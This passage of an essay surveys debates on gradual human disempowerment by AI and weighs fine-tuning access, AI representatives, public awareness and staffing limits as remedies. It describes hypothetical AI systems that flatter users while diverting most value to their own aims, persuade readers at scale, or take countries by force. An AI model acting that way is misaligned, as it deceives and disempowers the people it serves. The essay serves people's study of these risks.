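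Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies competing for customers who like flattery, and gradually ceasing to offer assistants that tell uncomfortable truths. Eventually people depend on AI that gives them a little of what they want and diverts more than 99 percent of the value to its own aims. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because millions of AI researchers could work on alignment while the problem developed, and AI that has to be truthful about things people can check might be truthful about the rest.

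### Kings and aristocrats

Kulveit's main example of formal power becoming ceremonial is the British monarchy. The government does many things in the King's name, but he decides almost none of them. A future president or chief executive could likewise sign whatever AI systems had decided.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II defied it and lost the throne to a rival who accepted tighter restrictions. After French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, British monarchs had good reason to give up their remaining powers peacefully when Parliament asked. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be systems taking some countries by force and the other countries surrendering, which is much closer to a traditional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

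The commenter thought persuasion had also played a smaller part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats came to agree with them. The French court read Voltaire partly because no royalist was as witty. AI systems that wrote most of what people read could win them over in the same way, but wit would no longer be scarce. If supporters of human control paid for only 1 percent of AI writing, their share might be about as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose it. A possible reply, based on Kulveit's view of culture, is that what people read also shapes what they want to read.

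Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours a nonviolent example. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. This is a better precedent for a quiet loss of influence, but the aristocrats lost power only relative to others, and few of them went hungry. Power also passed to more people, which is why most of us regard the change as progress. The example is weak evidence of how AI systems, or the few people who controlled them, would treat everyone else.

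As a modern example, Duvenaud noted that most of the big AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, were still private at the time, so ordinary people could not invest in them directly, however good the advice they received. Such exclusion moves wealth towards a small group of people, as Davidson would predict, but doesn't by itself move any to AI systems.

### Greenblatt's alternatives to limits

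Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also doubts that all humans would lose power. But in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he proposed three measures for people who worry about it, none of which would keep AI out of any kind of work.

The first would require AI companies to give outside firms enough access to fine-tune their models, which means training them further to change how they behave. These firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its users. Inspectors would check that the access was real, or secure third parties would hold copies of the models and provide the access themselves. Greenblatt compares this to rules that make telecoms companies open their networks to competitors. The AI companies could earn roughly as much as before but would have less control over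 what the models did for people. The system would still need safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

This duty would address part of the problem in Davidson's story about flattery. If the leading companies stopped selling truthful assistants, another firm could train one from their models, which they could not refuse to supply. An inspector could also test compliance fairly easily by asking an outside firm to make a specified change to a model.

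Greenblatt's second measure is to give each person an aligned AI representative that would advise them and act on their instructions. It could invest someone's savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money. It could also warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that they were losing control of a government, while they could still act. Greenblatt thinks these representatives would mostly solve the problem if people had them early enough.

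The third is greater public awareness, through more openness from AI companies, demonstrations of what AI can do, and frequent releases of new models. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between the AIs that represent people and the models that companies use internally. The aim is for people to bargain while they still have power, though Greenblatt suspects AI may advance too fast for this to help much.

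He ranks measures by how much they achieve for the effort. Redistribution and protecting democracy seem good to him, but he expects work on them now to achieve less. He is more sceptical of giving people better AI tools to help them compete. Businesses already have huge incentives to build those tools, and extra investment could speed up AI itself, so people might not keep adding value for any longer. This argument applies less to staffing rules, which keep people in work without improving AI, but those rules have the drawbacks of any legal requirement.

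Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the proposals, and commenters found some gaps. One argued that representatives would come too late. Until AI can replace most workers, skilled people with spare time will get more out of it than everyone else, and after that a displaced labourer's representative will have nothing to bargain with. The government might also require representatives to put obeying its laws first, and then change those laws. Another commenter replied that the powerful are split into rival factions, which might check one another if they have good AI.

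### Unequal representatives

In June 2025 Kulveit responded in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more computing power. The original paper had also recommended AI delegates, and he still thinks they would help somewhat.

Big companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can. Kulveit thinks AI would make this worse because both sides of a lawsuit currently rely on human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit the company's best person. If the company can run a top model for as long as it likes and the individual has a cheap one, he expects the individual to lose. He also thinks companies would gain more than individuals from switching to AI, because they now have to spread their thinking across many employees, who lose information and fail to coordinate.

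If a government gave each of 340 million people $1,000 of computing a year for their AI representative, it would spend $340 billion, far more than any company could spend on disputes with customers. But a company that spent $100,000 on computing for one case would still have a hundred times as much as the customer. Customers would need to pool their computing to match it, which Kulveit expects to be difficult because their representatives would serve different goals, while a company's AI systems could share information and work towards the same goal.

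Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence of what happens when some people have more capable AI representatives than others. In the experiment, AI agents traded belongings for 69 employees without consulting them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person's agent used a randomly assigned model, either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another market.

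People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people represented once by each model, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. The participants were volunteers at one company, and the stakes were small. But the result raises a problem for Greenblatt's first measure, because firms have little reason to compete on the quality of representatives if customers cannot tell which are good.

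Other experiments suggest that a minimum standard would prevent the worst outcomes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a party accepted a loss-making contract in up to 22.4 percent of the weakest models' deals, but in none of the best models' deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. A 2 percent gap is tolerable on one purchase but would add up across everything a person bought.

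*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies: a basic service for everyone and a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work in a market for used bicycles, where a buyer can choose another seller, but it would not help someone in a dispute with the tax authority.

One commenter on Kulveit's post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and ban all other AI of this kind. A court could take the milder step of capping the computing power each side used on a case, but a company could do most of its preparation before the case began. Either way, making representatives equal would require a new limit on AI. Kulveit concludes that technology is not enough and that people need something like a state committed to empowering them.

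### Waiting for problems to appear

Davidson argues that society can deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens, so he would leave most of the work until later. A slow loss of influence would give people years to study it with help from much better AI, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may be obvious only once it is too late to stop.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, also expects people to react, but less calmly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that gradual scenarios leave out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow a process down. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but they say little about people organising to resist and mostly assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain any revolt.

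Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. People may also act before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

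If he is right, legislatures may not need to plan every limit decades ahead, because angry voters will demand some. But resistance works best while workers are still needed. The screenwriters could stop production by striking because studios had no AI that could write equally good scripts. The Luddites had less success, and Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death. Jedlička points out that people whose income depends on AI may also organise to defend it.

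He also suggests that redistribution and protected roles could stop the people who lose most from AI from forming a hostile movement. A limit adopted in advance could therefore be worth having because it prevented violence, even if it did little to preserve human influence. Limits that a government drafted during a revolt would probably be worse than ones it had tested beforehand.

Jedlička uses history to illustrate possibilities rather than to predict, and he does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt.

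### The facts that decide whether limits are worth their cost

The better people can align AI and prove it is aligned, the more they lose by limiting its autonomy. If an agency could show that its software decided benefit claims more fairly than its staff, paying 385 people to review every decision would mostly waste money. If it could show only that the software did well on tests, the reviewers would protect against failures the tests had missed. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that current systems are not aligned.

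Which limits on AI are worth having depends on whom it obeys. If everyone had a loyal AI representative with comparable computing power, there would be much less reason to require human staff in banks or ministries. But if the most capable AI obeyed only governments and large companies, better alignment could make matters worse for everyone else, because an army of perfectly obedient AI would never refuse an order. Rules that kept people in the security forces could then be worth having even if they had serious drawbacks.

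People also disagree about how hard competition would push leaders to act against human interests, including their own. Davidson asks for concrete cases, such as an economy that stops producing food, and for an estimate of how strong the incentive would be. He is probably right that leaders would avoid such outcomes if they could do so without giving up much.

The speed of the transition also matters, but it does not clearly favour either side. If the transition took 30 years, governments could observe its effects and correct many mistakes, as Davidson hopes, though by the end citizens might have less power to make them do so. If it took three years, a legislature might pass nothing in time, so only limits already in force would help. A limit that survived for five years would outlast a three-year transition but cover only a sixth of a 30-year one.
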